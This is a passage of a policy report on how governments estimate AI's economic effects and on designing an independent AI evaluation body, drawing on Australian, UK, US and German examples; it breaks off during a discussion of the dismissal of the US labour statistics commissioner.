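Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it captures growth that longer hours or more equipment can't explain. A warehouse that buys a second forklift for the same staff raises its labour productivity. If it moves more boxes with the same staff and the same forklift, both measures rise.

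The commission reviewed studies estimating that AI would add between 0.5 and 13 per cent to multifactor productivity over the next decade. After examining their assumptions, it judged that a gain above 2.3 per cent was likely. Many studies of this kind multiply a few numbers together. As an invented example, suppose AI could help with tasks that make up 20 per cent of the economy's costs, firms find it worthwhile in half of those, and it cuts the cost of each by 23 per cent. The gain is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.23, or 2.3 per cent. If firms adopt AI in only a quarter of the tasks, the gain halves. Nobody has good data on how many tasks firms will use AI for, so the published estimates differ widely.

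The commission then converted its figure into labour productivity, a step it called a "back of the envelope estimate". The usual formula is:

labour productivity growth = multifactor productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

When workers become more productive, firms normally give them more equipment. If capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, growth in output per hour equals multifactor growth divided by labour's share of income. The commission's two figures fit this if workers receive about 53 per cent of national income, since 2.3 ÷ 0.53 is about 4.3.

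On that reading, almost half of the 4.3 per cent depends on extra investment. The commission reported that Australian businesses invest little by international standards and appear to be adopting AI more slowly than their foreign peers. The 4.3 per cent is therefore less certain than the 2.3 per cent that does not depend on extra investment.

The commission also expressed the gain as $116 billion of extra GDP, and this became the headline. On the interim report's web page, the Productivity Commission said AI would probably add more than $116 billion to economic activity "over the next decade". The figure seems to be the extra output in a single year once the whole gain has arrived, because it equals 4.3 per cent of Australia's annual GDP, which was about $2.7 trillion. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be more than $600 billion. Ministers and journalists quote such numbers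 for years, and it is easy to mistake this one for a ten-year total, which would understate the gain by a factor of five.

The $116 billion estimate also assumes that population, working hours and employment stay at their current levels, so it excludes any jobs lost to AI. Yet the commission cited modelling by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on workforce needs, in which AI first reduces employment and only later increases it. The AI chapter does not split the $116 billion between wages and profits, although the terms of reference asked for distributional effects where possible. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, objected to this in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), calling the assumption that higher productivity trickles down to wages "increasingly tenuous".

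Some omissions make the estimate too low. The commission noted that official statistics undercount free products and improvements in quality, and that AI might speed up science and so raise growth permanently.

The commission acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" every time it gave the main estimate in its summary and AI chapter, but it did not say what probability it meant by "likely". It also gave only a floor, saying that the gain would probably exceed 2.3 per cent, so readers can't tell whether 5 per cent would be surprising. The Act's rule about running two models applies to formal economic modelling and probably doesn't cover a back-of-the-envelope conversion.

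A gain of 4.3 per cent over ten years is about 0.4 per cent a year. Bill Browne, in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), noted that this roughly maintains the status quo, as do the Treasury's latest long-term projections. Companies are spending trillions of dollars to build machines that match or exceed human experts. If they succeed, an estimate that multiplies today's tasks by today's cost savings will miss most of the effects.

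### Regulation as a last resort

The commission advised Australian governments to regulate AI specifically only as a last resort. It said each regulator should first do a "gap analysis" to check whether existing law covers the additional harm that AI causes in its field. If it doesn't, the government should clarify the law or enforce it better, or else pass a new one that applies whatever technology people use. The commission's model was a 2024 law on sexual deepfakes, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake.

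This advice addressed the government's September 2024 proposal, then still under consideration, for ten mandatory "guardrails" on AI in high-risk settings, including testing, risk planning and transparency. The commission thought the guardrails were sensible as voluntary guidance. It argued that making them law would duplicate existing rules in fields such as medical devices, might classify ordinary chatbots as high-risk, and would regulate companies' procedures without directly preventing harm.

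Business groups mostly agreed, but unions, children's charities and groups concerned with catastrophic risk did not, and many of them argued that AI was moving too fast for the government to wait. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, objected more specifically that regulators need mandatory guardrails to enforce existing law. It proposed a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. Researchers at a national centre on automated decision-making added that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to them.

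The commission replied that a government that drafts guardrails before the gap analyses are done cannot know how the guardrails will fit with other laws. That is a fair point about drafting, but it does not answer the objection about delay. The commission wanted the analyses done "as soon as possible" but set no date, and it did not estimate how much harm people could suffer in the meantime.

The commission collected other people's estimates of the cost of regulating too much. It cited studies finding that technology venture investment fell 24 per cent after the EU's data protection law and that the law halved the entry of new apps into the market. The commission admitted that most of this evidence is short-term, and it did not compare these losses with any estimate of what Europeans gained in privacy.

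Before King and Abramson signed the report, the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing law and dropped the mandatory guardrails as a first response, which the commission welcomed. The commission's interim report may have influenced the plan, but industry had also been asking ministers directly for the same approach.

### The retreat on copyright

Australian law requires AI developers to get a licence to copy protected works for model training. Most training takes place overseas, where Australian law does not apply. Technology companies wanted an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for training without permission. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, said the law was a barrier to companies that wanted to train or host models in the country.

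The interim report asked whether copyright law needed to change to help AI development and raised an exception as an option, but did not recommend one. Writers, musicians and their organisations saw the question as a threat and campaigned against it. The Law Council of Australia, the country's main legal body, was less alarmed. Its submission, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), concluded that copyright law was unlikely to need major reform. In October, while the commission was still writing its final report, the government ruled out an exception.

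In December the commission called any change to the law premature. It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring whether a licensing market develops for ordinary web pages, how AI affects creators' incomes, and how foreign courts limit their own exceptions. If the problems remained, the government could then set up an independent review.

One reading is that the consultation worked. A short discussion in the interim report became a full chapter, which drew on the submissions and the roundtable and gave reasons that anyone can check. Licensing deals were spreading among large publishers, and foreign courts had not settled what their own laws allowed. The commission had also concluded that most of Australia's economic benefit would come from using AI rather than training it, which weakens the case for an exception. Its 2016 recommendation of looser rules suggests that it was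 not acting out of sympathy for copyright.

The other reading is that the campaign persuaded ministers to rule out an exception, and the commission then did not recommend one because ministers would only have rejected it again. The foreign lawsuits and the licensing deals were under way before August, so the commission could already have made much of the case for waiting when it first raised the idea.

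Neither reading fully fits the final text. The commission still described copyright as an obstacle to training AI in Australia, and it suggested the later review might consider whether copyright is still the right way to reward creators. A body that had simply given in to the creative industries would have left that out. Most likely, the evidence justified waiting and the politics made waiting easy. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, because the government announced its decision before its adviser had finished. Ministers who want to learn from an inquiry, and want others to believe its findings, should not announce a decision until it reports. The body could help by publishing, for each draft proposal it drops, the submissions or data that changed its mind.

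### The government's response

The Australian government does not appear to have published a formal response to the commission's report by early December 2026, almost a year after its release. It responded to a Senate committee's inquiry into AI in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), but that committee had reported in November 2024.

Work on AI policy continued without a government reply to the commission. In July 2026 the government announced an office to coordinate AI regulation, iTnews reported in *Australia to establish government AI office*. *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (Grattan, 2026) reports that a Treasury paper in September found that AI had so far had limited effects on the labour market but concluded that these would accelerate unevenly. A parliamentary committee on AI published its final report in November. The commission's advice on guardrails prevailed,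 at least for a time, but the government has not had to say publicly which of the commission's other AI recommendations it accepts.

### How the budget forecasters treat AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must make ten-year projections whether or not the effects of AI are known. Its February 2026 outlook lists wider use of generative AI among the influences on growth (CBO, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gives the effect as a small one, 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from 2026 to 2036. Output would then be 1 per cent higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI, according to Fortune (2026).

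CBO published this estimate even though it was unwelcome to the Trump administration, which expected the economy to grow by 3 per cent a year. CBO projected 1.8 per cent, partly because lower immigration would slow the growth of the workforce. Lawder and Cowan, reporting for Reuters, noted that the small allowance for AI undercut the administration's argument for lower interest rates. However, CBO gave neither a figure for AI nor a range in the summary of its outlook, so most readers would not learn how confident it was.

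The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes a larger effect from AI and is more open about its doubts, calling the scale and timing of any effect "highly uncertain". Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. That is almost a fifth of the 1.1 per cent productivity growth the OBR expects in 2031.

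| Body | Estimated effect of AI | Approximate effect per year | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity Commission, December 2025 | Multifactor productivity up by more than 2.3%, labour productivity by about 4.3%, over a decade | 0.2 and 0.4 points | "Likely", with considerable uncertainty |
| CBO, February 2026 | Output 1% higher by 2036 | 0.1 points | No range in the summary |
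| OBR, October 2026 | Faster productivity growth by the medium term | 0.2 points | "Highly uncertain" |

The British budget depends on that 0.2 points more than its size suggests. The OBR had earlier estimated that if productivity growth were 0.5 points a year lower than forecast, borrowing would be about £40 billion higher by 2030–31. At the same ratio, losing the AI effect would add roughly £16 billion to borrowing, compared with the £22 billion surplus on day-to-day spending that the government plans for that year.

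The OBR has looked for evidence that the effect has begun. It reasoned that productivity should speed up first in the industries that produce AI and then in those that use it. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6 per cent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 per cent in the previous period. But it also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters much less, and information and communication had been growing by 5.6 per cent a year before the pandemic. The OBR drew no firm conclusion. Only 30 per cent of businesses reported using any AI in September 2026, though that was twice the share two years earlier.

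Estimates of past productivity growth are also uncertain. In September the UK's statistics office adopted a better method of counting hours worked, which raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent. That revision is three times the size of the OBR's allowance for AI. It hardly changes output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue.

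The OBR's five-year forecast also leaves out much of the effect it expects from AI. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR's November 2025 analysis allowed for a boost of as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second five.

In July 2025 a member of parliament asked the chancellor to have the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) model a scenario in which AI sped up productivity. Parallel Parliament's *Economic Situation* (2025) records a minister's reply that all judgements about AI in the forecasts were for the OBR to make. Australia's Treasurer, by contrast, could have ordered such a study.

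### The questions these bodies did not have to answer

CBO and the OBR study AI because it affects tax revenue and borrowing. If AI put a million people out of work and taxes on higher profits replaced the taxes those workers had paid, the budget forecast might barely change. Neither body is responsible for judging whether an AI system is safe or whether an employer uses it fairly.

The Australian commission had more freedom, so its omissions are more instructive. It quoted an international scientific report that lists biological attacks and loss of control among AI's dangers, but its AI chapter never returned to loss of control. It argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Unions told it that the law on consulting workers about major changes was inadequate for AI, while employers said it was adequate. The commission recorded the disagreement but made no recommendation on it.

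The productivity inquiry gave some attention to rights. It recommended a legal duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, and wanted the government to monitor creators' incomes. But it presented the privacy duty largely as a way to cut pointless paperwork and encourage people to share data, which reflects its focus on productivity.

Australia has other bodies for some of this work. Its new AI Safety Institute is supposed to monitor and test AI systems, and Jobs and Skills Australia studies employment. Dividing the work has advantages, since economists are poor judges of biological risk, but it leaves a minister with a $116 billion estimate of the benefits and no comparable figure for the harms. Chalmers had told the commission to quantify the benefits of reform where possible. If he had asked it to do the same for the harms, it would have had to produce a second estimate or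 explain publicly why it could not.

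## Setting the mandate and getting findings used

The Australian inquiry had two weaknesses that had little to do with its economics. The Treasurer asked about benefits but not harms, and the government does not appear to have replied to the final report. A body's mandate, the law or agreement that sets its job, can guard against both.

### Where the body sits

A body inside parliament works for the people who vote on laws. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes lobbyists for AI companies offering draft bills to members of Congress who are short of technical help. A parliamentary office could tell every party what such a bill would do. But its influence depends on how much power its clients have. Graves and Schuman point out that American party leaders now settle many questions that committees once did, and that committees have fewer specialist staff to absorb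 a long report. A new office built like OTA might therefore serve less powerful clients than OTA did.

A unit inside a ministry learns about decisions early and can use departmental data without negotiating for access. That suits a government that wants to know whether its own AI pilots work. But the minister controls the unit's publications and its staff's careers, so few outsiders would trust it once the minister had taken a side.

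Parliament could also give the job to an existing agency, which is cheaper. Graves and Schuman worry that GAO's culture is a poor fit, because its auditors are good at finding out whether a programme wasted money but less used to questions with a large ethical element, such as how social media affects democracy. They would leave federal programmes to GAO and create a second, smaller office for private technology.

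An arm's-length body has its own statute, board and budget. One example is the UK's Climate Change Committee (CCC), which advises on cutting emissions and reports to Parliament. Such a body can employ enough economists, engineers and survey statisticians to cover a difficult subject, but ministers and legislators can easily forget about it.

Germany's lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, invites bids every five years to run its technology assessment office, TAB (Grunwald 2026, in *Science Advice to Parliaments*). A research institute in Karlsruhe has run TAB since 1990, sometimes with partners. The contract requires neutrality, and TAB's head takes no instructions from the institute's management, so the institute cannot use TAB to lobby for itself. Armin Grunwald, who heads TAB, attributes its 35-year survival to this arrangement.

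An arm's-length body that reports to parliament is usually the best choice for AI. It will need more specialists than a parliamentary office normally has, and a legal right to company data. A small country that cannot afford such a body could copy the German contract.

### What it covers and who may ask

If the law limits the body to the economy, it will be easy to staff but will leave out safety and rights, as Australia's inquiry largely did. If the law covers everything, the body may study each subject superficially. Suppose it has 60 researchers, keeps 15 for short notes, and needs nine for each year-long inquiry. It can run five inquiries at a time, too few to cover even work, health, schools, policing, elections and safety. The law should therefore allow the body to study any effect of AI on the public, but require it to publish a short list of subjects each year and name the agencies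 to which it is leaving the rest.

OTA took requests from committee chairs, but a new body should take them from more people. Graves and Schuman suggest giving a request signed by, say, a tenth of a chamber's members the same weight as one from senior members, and offering ordinary members shorter reports.

TAB asks more widely still, inviting every committee and party group to propose topics about every 18 months. It receives 40 to 50 requests and can fund about a dozen projects. Its staff propose a selection, which the research committee must approve by consensus. Grunwald says this prevents the governing parties from suppressing the opposition's topics. But consensus also lets the governing parties block a topic, so it protects the opposition only if each party accepts the others' choices in return for its own. An older description of TAB, in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA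 Institutions* compiled by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary offices, gives the threshold for accepting a proposal as a third of the committee's members. A one-third threshold would be safer for AI, where a governing party may have a large investment deal to protect.

The remaining choice is whether to give the body own-initiative power, the right to open an inquiry without being asked. Grunwald opposes it for TAB because he regards setting the agenda as a political act, and an office that picks its own topics may pick ones that parliament doesn't care about. But a ministry that has just bought an AI system is unlikely to ask for a study of it. A reasonable compromise would be a law that lets the body choose a fixed share of its work, such as a quarter. Parliament can also require regular reports by law, so that nobody has to request them. The CCC must report every year on progress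 in cutting emissions, and an AI body could have the same duty to report on employment.

### Whether it should run its own tests

A body that cannot test AI itself has to trust developers' results or wait for academics to run tests. But people who can test advanced models are scarce and expensive, and their results go out of date within months. If the body's laboratory depends on companies for early access to models, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Model tests also do not measure the effects a system has had in use.

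Trials with people are a better use of the money. Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, for example, needed only publicly available models. The law should let the body run surveys and trials of AI in use, buy model tests from others, and pay a second laboratory to repeat some of those tests. Without the repeats, the body could not tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

### Findings, options or recommendations

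The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology publishes impartial briefings on the evidence (POST, *What we do*). Opponents find it hard to call a plain account of the evidence partisan, but ministers can easily ignore one because it makes no proposal for them to reject. A minister could welcome a finding that AI has cut junior hiring in law firms and then do nothing.

Like OTA, TAB normally compares options and leaves the choice between values to elected politicians. Some of its studies have led directly to action. In 2003, after a TAB study on nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government to fund research into the health risks of very small particles. Most TAB studies have had a more indirect influence. Grunwald suspects that TAB gets little press coverage partly because its reports are balanced and journalists prefer polarising statements.

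Options can be biased too. A 1993 OTA staff review, which Graves and Schuman cite, concluded that the office needed a more rigorous method for developing options, and that its options may have favoured federal action over market solutions.

Recommendations have the most influence, because they give journalists a headline and the opposition a list to check the government against. They also make the body a party to the dispute. The UK's Climate Change Committee can make recommendations with less damage to its reputation because Parliament has already set the goal, net zero emissions by 2050, and the committee advises on how to reach it. No parliament has decided how many translators' jobs it would accept losing in exchange for cheaper translation, so a body that made recommendations on that question would be choosing the goal as well as the means.

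An AI body should therefore publish findings and options as a rule. It should make recommendations where parliament has written the goal into law, or where the advice is about evidence, such as adding a question on AI to the national labour survey.

### A rapid note and a full inquiry

Legislators settle some AI questions within weeks, while an inquiry with new data and a public draft takes about a year. A body that publishes only long reports also looks idle. In 1995 Senator Harry Reid complained that OTA had produced 50 major reports in a year while the Congressional Research Service had produced 11,000. Twenty-five years later, after OTA had closed, Graves and Schuman found that the Research Service had actually produced 1,291, with over five times OTA's staff, and that its reports were much shorter.

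The body should offer two products, with a different promise for each:

| | Rapid note | Full inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of work | Six weeks | Twelve months |
| Question | One narrow question, agreed with the requester in the first week | Issues paper and call for submissions in months 1 and 2 |
| Evidence | Published studies, official statistics and about ten interviews, weeks 2 to 4 | New surveys, trials and company data, months 3 to 7 |
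| Checking | Two outside reviewers, at least one likely to disagree, week 5 | Public draft, submissions and hearings, months 8 to 10 |
| Promise | A fair account of existing evidence and its gaps | An estimate with a range, which critics have had a chance to attack |
| Limit | May miss studies; contains no new estimate | May describe models that people have stopped using |

A systematic review, which tries to find every relevant study, typically takes researchers at least a year, while a rapid review takes between three weeks and six months. LSE's *Quick but not dirty* (2022) reports little agreement on where to save the time. Reviewers who read only recent work may miss something essential. For example, a POST rapid review of water fluoridation in 2021 needed a study from the 1970s. Searching only journals misses reports from think tanks and industry, which would be a serious gap for AI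 because much of the newest evidence appears first in company reports and unpublished papers. Each rapid note should state where its authors looked and give a date after which nobody should rely on it.

POST tried this kind of work with university researchers in 2023. Its *Rapid Evidence Assessments* warns readers not to rely on the assessments as advice. Busy legislators will do so anyway, so a confidence rating beside each finding would protect them better than a general disclaimer.

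AI can shorten the search for evidence. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes officials using it because the traditional method was slow enough to delay policy work. An AI evaluation body that did this would be using a product of the companies it studies, so it should publish which model it used and have a person check every study that supports a main finding.

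A body can also respond quickly more easily if it has already done the longer-term research. In November 2026 the government was reviewing the rule that makes manufacturers sell a rising share of electric vehicles. The Climate Change Committee's *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026) reports that the committee's chair wrote to the transport secretary during the review with new evidence, warning that weakening the rule would probably make the UK miss its legal targets. The committee had assessed the same rule in its annual report five months earlier. An AI body should keep its surveys running after an inquiry ends. Graves and Schuman recommend regular updates on a handful of subjects, including AI, instead of one-off reports.

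Updates would also help with the limit in the last row of the table. If the body tests a chatbot on patients in month four, it can repeat part of the trial with a newer model in month ten and report whether the result has changed.

### The duty to respond

A duty to respond is a legal requirement that government answer a finding publicly by a deadline. The UK has had one for climate policy since 2008. *The Committee on Climate Change*, Part 2 of the Climate Change Act, requires the minister to lay before Parliament "a response to the points raised by each report" on progress. The minister must consult the devolved governments on a draft and reply by 15 October in the year of the report. The minister can extend this deadline by an order, which stands unless Parliament votes it down. The section imposing this duty sets no standard for the reply and no penalty for a poor one.

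Governments made orders extending the deadline for their reply in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. After the first, *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2022), the UK government published *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) on 30 March 2023, more than five months after the usual date. The 2023 extension was only 16 days, which the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2023) justified as time to lay the reply before Parliament. In 2024 a newly elected government had a better reason for the delay. Its reply, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, came on 17 December, the date on the covering letter from Miliband (2024). Ministers have always replied,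 whereas Australia's Productivity Commission cannot count on a reply.

The content of the replies is a bigger problem than their timing. In 2019 the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the government had "a plan for a plan" (Committee on Climate Change, *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report*, 2019). The UK government's December 2024 reply, *Accelerating to net zero*, claimed that ministers were "already acting or partially acting" on all 35 recommendations. The first was to make electricity cheaper by taking the cost of older policies off electricity bills. Six months later the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025) found "no clear progress" on this and again listed it first. The November 2025 budget moved some of these costs from household bills to general taxation, although ministers presented this mainly as help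 with the cost of living.

Ministers faced no legal penalty for the delay. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for 93 of the 157 million tonnes of emissions cuts that the UK needs for its 2030 international target. Members of Parliament (MPs) questioned the committee's chief executive about that report in September, at a hearing listed in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). The duty to reply in writing did let anyone compare the government's claim of December 2024 with the Climate Change Committee's finding of June 2025. Without a written reply, ministers could have said that they had never accepted the advice.

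The Act has a stronger duty for carbon budgets, the legal caps on emissions over five-year periods. Ministers must publish their reasons if they set a cap at a different level from the one the committee recommends. In June 2026 the government accepted the committee's headline advice on the seventh budget, a cut of about 87 per cent for 2038 to 2042, and Parliament passed it into law, as Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) reports. This may be partly because a target for 2038 requires little of today's ministers. But the duty also applies when ministers have to make a decision, whereas they can reply to a progress report by listing things they were already doing.

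An AI law could copy both duties and close the gaps. The government should have to answer each finding and recommendation separately. If it accepts one "partially", it should have to specify which part, who will act and by when. Only a vote of parliament should be able to extend the deadline. When ministers introduce a bill on a subject the body has studied, they should have to publish an explanation of how the bill fits the findings.

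### How European offices create demand

A duty to respond compels recipients to reply to findings, but it doesn't make them interested. Erica Goldman wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that OTA was credible and legitimate but never relevant. Several European offices have remained relevant by staying close to legislators.

POST's board meets every quarter. Its members, listed in *About our board*, are MPs and members of the House of Lords in rough proportion to party strength, along with outside scientists and parliamentary officials. POST's staff develop most of the proposals themselves, according to the older EPTA table, but they talk continually to parliamentarians and committee staff. Legislators therefore see their own concerns in the programme without having to draft a request. In a 2009 survey of 52 parliamentarians, 90 per cent used POST's work to inform debate and half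 used it in select committees, which scrutinise the government. However, POST ran the survey itself, and the sample was so small that the 4 per cent of MPs who said they would not use POST must have been one person. A better measure, which Graves and Schuman mention, is how often debates and committee reports cite an office's work.

TAB has one contact from each party in the Bundestag, and its staff present results in person to committees and party working groups. The Bundestag's research committee approves each report, but this means only that TAB has done the work it was commissioned to do. The parties argue about the content afterwards, so a member can approve a report without endorsing it. TAB has to keep rebuilding its audience, because 60 to 80 per cent of the members of the Bundestag's committees are new after each election. It began by writing reports of several hundred pages and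 has added short formats over the past ten years.

Other countries set their offices at different distances from politicians. Politicians lead the French office, while the Dutch Rathenau Institute belongs to the national academy of sciences and Switzerland's TA-SWISS is attached to the Swiss academies. All of these have lasted for decades, so survival alone can't show which distance is best. Grunwald also notes that populist parties have harmed parliamentary technology assessment in some European countries, though not yet in Germany. The useful difference between TAB and OTA is that every committee and party in the Bundestag can ask TAB for a study, whereas OTA served a handful of committees.

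### Signs that the mandate is failing

A body can publish good work for years before anyone notices that its mandate is failing. Late reports are the easiest failure to detect. When the body accepts a request, it should record the date of the decision the study is meant to inform, and each year it should publish how many reports arrived in time.

Overlap occurs when two agencies ask the same companies for the same data. Graves and Schuman would sort requests by subject and let the heads of the two offices settle doubtful cases. This would work for AI if the body signed such an agreement with the auditor, the statistics office and any model-testing institute. But a second opinion on the same data is sometimes valuable, as Jones argued about the rivals that Australia's Productivity Commission has lost.

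If the remit is too wide for the staff, the body will announce subjects and then publish only rapid notes on them, or hire consultants to write its main inquiries. The remedy is to drop some subjects openly.

If the body avoids topics that might cause trouble, this is hard to detect because there is no report to examine. The body should therefore publish every request it refuses, with the reason. If no minister or large AI company has objected to any topic on its list in three years, parliament should ask why.

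### A model mandate

1. The body studies how the use of AI affects people's work, income, health, safety, rights and public services. It makes no rules and punishes no one.
2. It has its own statute and budget, and reports to parliament.
3. A parliamentary committee, a tenth of the members of either chamber, or a minister may ask for a study. The body chooses a quarter of its studies itself.
4. Each year it asks every party for topics, publishes a short list, and gives reasons for the requests it refuses.
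5. Each year, without waiting for a request, it reports on AI and employment.
6. It may run surveys and trials, and pay others to test AI systems.
7. It answers narrow questions in six weeks and holds full inquiries in twelve months. Every rapid note carries an expiry date.
8. It publishes findings and options. It makes recommendations only where parliament has set the goal in law, or where the country needs better evidence.
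9. The government answers each finding and recommendation of a full inquiry within three months. It states what it accepts, what it rejects and why, who will act, and by when. Only a vote of parliament can extend the deadline.
10. The body publishes its opinion of the government's answer, and a parliamentary committee questions both of them in public.
11. Every five years, outside reviewers check whether its findings were right, on time and used.

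## Protecting the body from the government of the day

A good mandate is worth little if ministers can replace the people who carry it out or stop paying them. Governments have several ways to do this, most of them legal, and each of the usual safeguards blocks only some of them.

### What central banks show about legal protection

The best evidence comes from central banks. Many countries gave them legal independence so that politicians could not cut interest rates before an election, and economists have spent decades checking whether the laws worked. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the laws of up to 72 countries from 0 to 1. A law scored 1 for term length if the governor served more than eight years, and 0 if the term was less than four. It scored 1 for appointment if the bank's own board chose the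 governor, and 0 if one or two ministers did.

They then counted how often governors actually changed. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. Across all the countries, the legal score had almost no correlation with the turnover of governors. Longer legal terms went with lower turnover, but explained only about 7 per cent of the variation.

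Turnover is a rough measure of independence, because a central bank governor may also keep the job by doing what the government wants. Legal independence seemed to matter more in rich countries, where it was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries it was not, and governor turnover was the better guide to inflation.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged 38 per cent politically motivated. The share was 13 per cent in advanced economies and 48 per cent in emerging ones. Governors who left in a politically motivated change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for other governors. A country's score for the legal independence of its central bank did not predict how often such changes happened.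 The classification depends on press reports, so it probably misses governments that applied pressure discreetly.

The most awkward finding for a designer is that reforms meant to shield central bank governors from politics did not lead to more independent appointments. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) rated 317 new governors in 57 countries on their independence from the politicians who chose them, using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists. Where the bank also had the power to set monetary policy, the reforms were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues suggest that politicians who lose one means of control turn to another.

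Ministers have less reason to pack an evaluation body with allies than to pack a central bank, because an evaluation body does not set interest rates. They will have more reason to do so if its findings begin to affect budgets and elections.

### The statute, the appointments and the qualifications

If a minister sets up a body by administrative decision, the next minister can close it the same way. A founding statute means the government needs parliament's approval to close it. But politicians can also disable a body without repealing its statute, as Congress did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The statute therefore has to cover appointments, dismissal, staff, money and the right to publish, because a hostile minister would use any of these to weaken the body.

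Appointments are safest when no single politician controls them. A parliamentary veto helps, but a government can respond by nominating nobody, and the British Treasury took more than six months to name a new chair for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). An acting head who wants the permanent job is in a weak position to publish bad news. One remedy is a cross-party committee that publishes a shortlist of three. If the minister has not chosen within 60 days, the committee's first choice takes the post. The minister can still pick the most compliant of the three, so the opposition needs enough votes on the committee to block unsuitable candidates.

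Most statutes also require relevant experience, but ministers can get round this by finding a loyal person who qualifies. In the data of Bolhuis and colleagues, 34 per cent of governors appointed in a politically motivated change had a doctorate, against 60 per cent of the others, and 32 per cent came mainly from central banking, against 56 per cent. A strict rule on credentials would have excluded some of the political appointees, but about a third would have met it. The two groups differed more sharply in party membership. When they started, 30 per cent of the political appointees belonged to a party, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. A ban on current party members and recent ministerial advisers is therefore worth having, although it could miss a friend of the minister who has never joined a party.

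### Staggered terms

If all the members' terms end together, one government can replace the whole board. Staggered terms spread the vacancies out. Suppose a board has nine seats and six-year terms, staggered so that one seat falls vacant every eight months. A government in office for four years would fill six of the nine seats.

If board terms last T years and a government lasts g years, that government fills a share g/T of the seats, up to the whole board, regardless of the board's size. To keep that share below half, T must be more than twice g.

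| Length of term | Share filled in four years | Share filled in eight years | Average time since members' appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 100% | 100% | 2 years |
| 6 years | 67% | 100% | 3 years |
| 7 years | 57% | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 40% | 80% | 5 years |
| 14 years | 29% | 57% | 7 years |
| 18 years | 22% | 44% | 9 years |

The table assumes that members serve their full terms. If they leave early, T should be the time they actually serve. Central bank governors in Bolhuis and colleagues' sample served 5.1 years on average. If board members did the same, a four-year government would fill 78 per cent of the seats.

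The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is an example of how custom can weaken the protection of staggered terms. It has five members on staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Under that schedule a president would need most of a four-year term to fill three seats, but by custom the outgoing chair resigns when a new president takes office. In January 2025 the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Within weeks its chair, Lina Khan, resigned, which gave President Trump a seat to fill and the prospect of a majority.

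Long terms have a drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI, because members may have been appointed before important developments. In December 2026, the average member of a board with ten-year terms would have taken office in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. With six-year terms, the average member would have taken office in late 2023.

The law can reduce the conflict between long terms and current technical knowledge in two ways. It can let opposition parties fill some of the seats. If they fill a third of the vacancies and the government fills the rest, a government in office for four years would appoint 44 per cent of a board with six-year terms. The law can also assign work that needs current technical knowledge to people outside the board. Board members would approve the programme and protect the right to publish, which does not require them to have trained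 a model recently. The body would hire specialists on three-year contracts and recruit a fresh panel for each study.

Terms should also not be renewable, unlike those of Australia's commissioners, so that no member has a second term to hope for.

### Dismissal and control of staff

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official employment figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He called the report "rigged" but gave no evidence, according to *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served under both parties defended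 her and the bureau.

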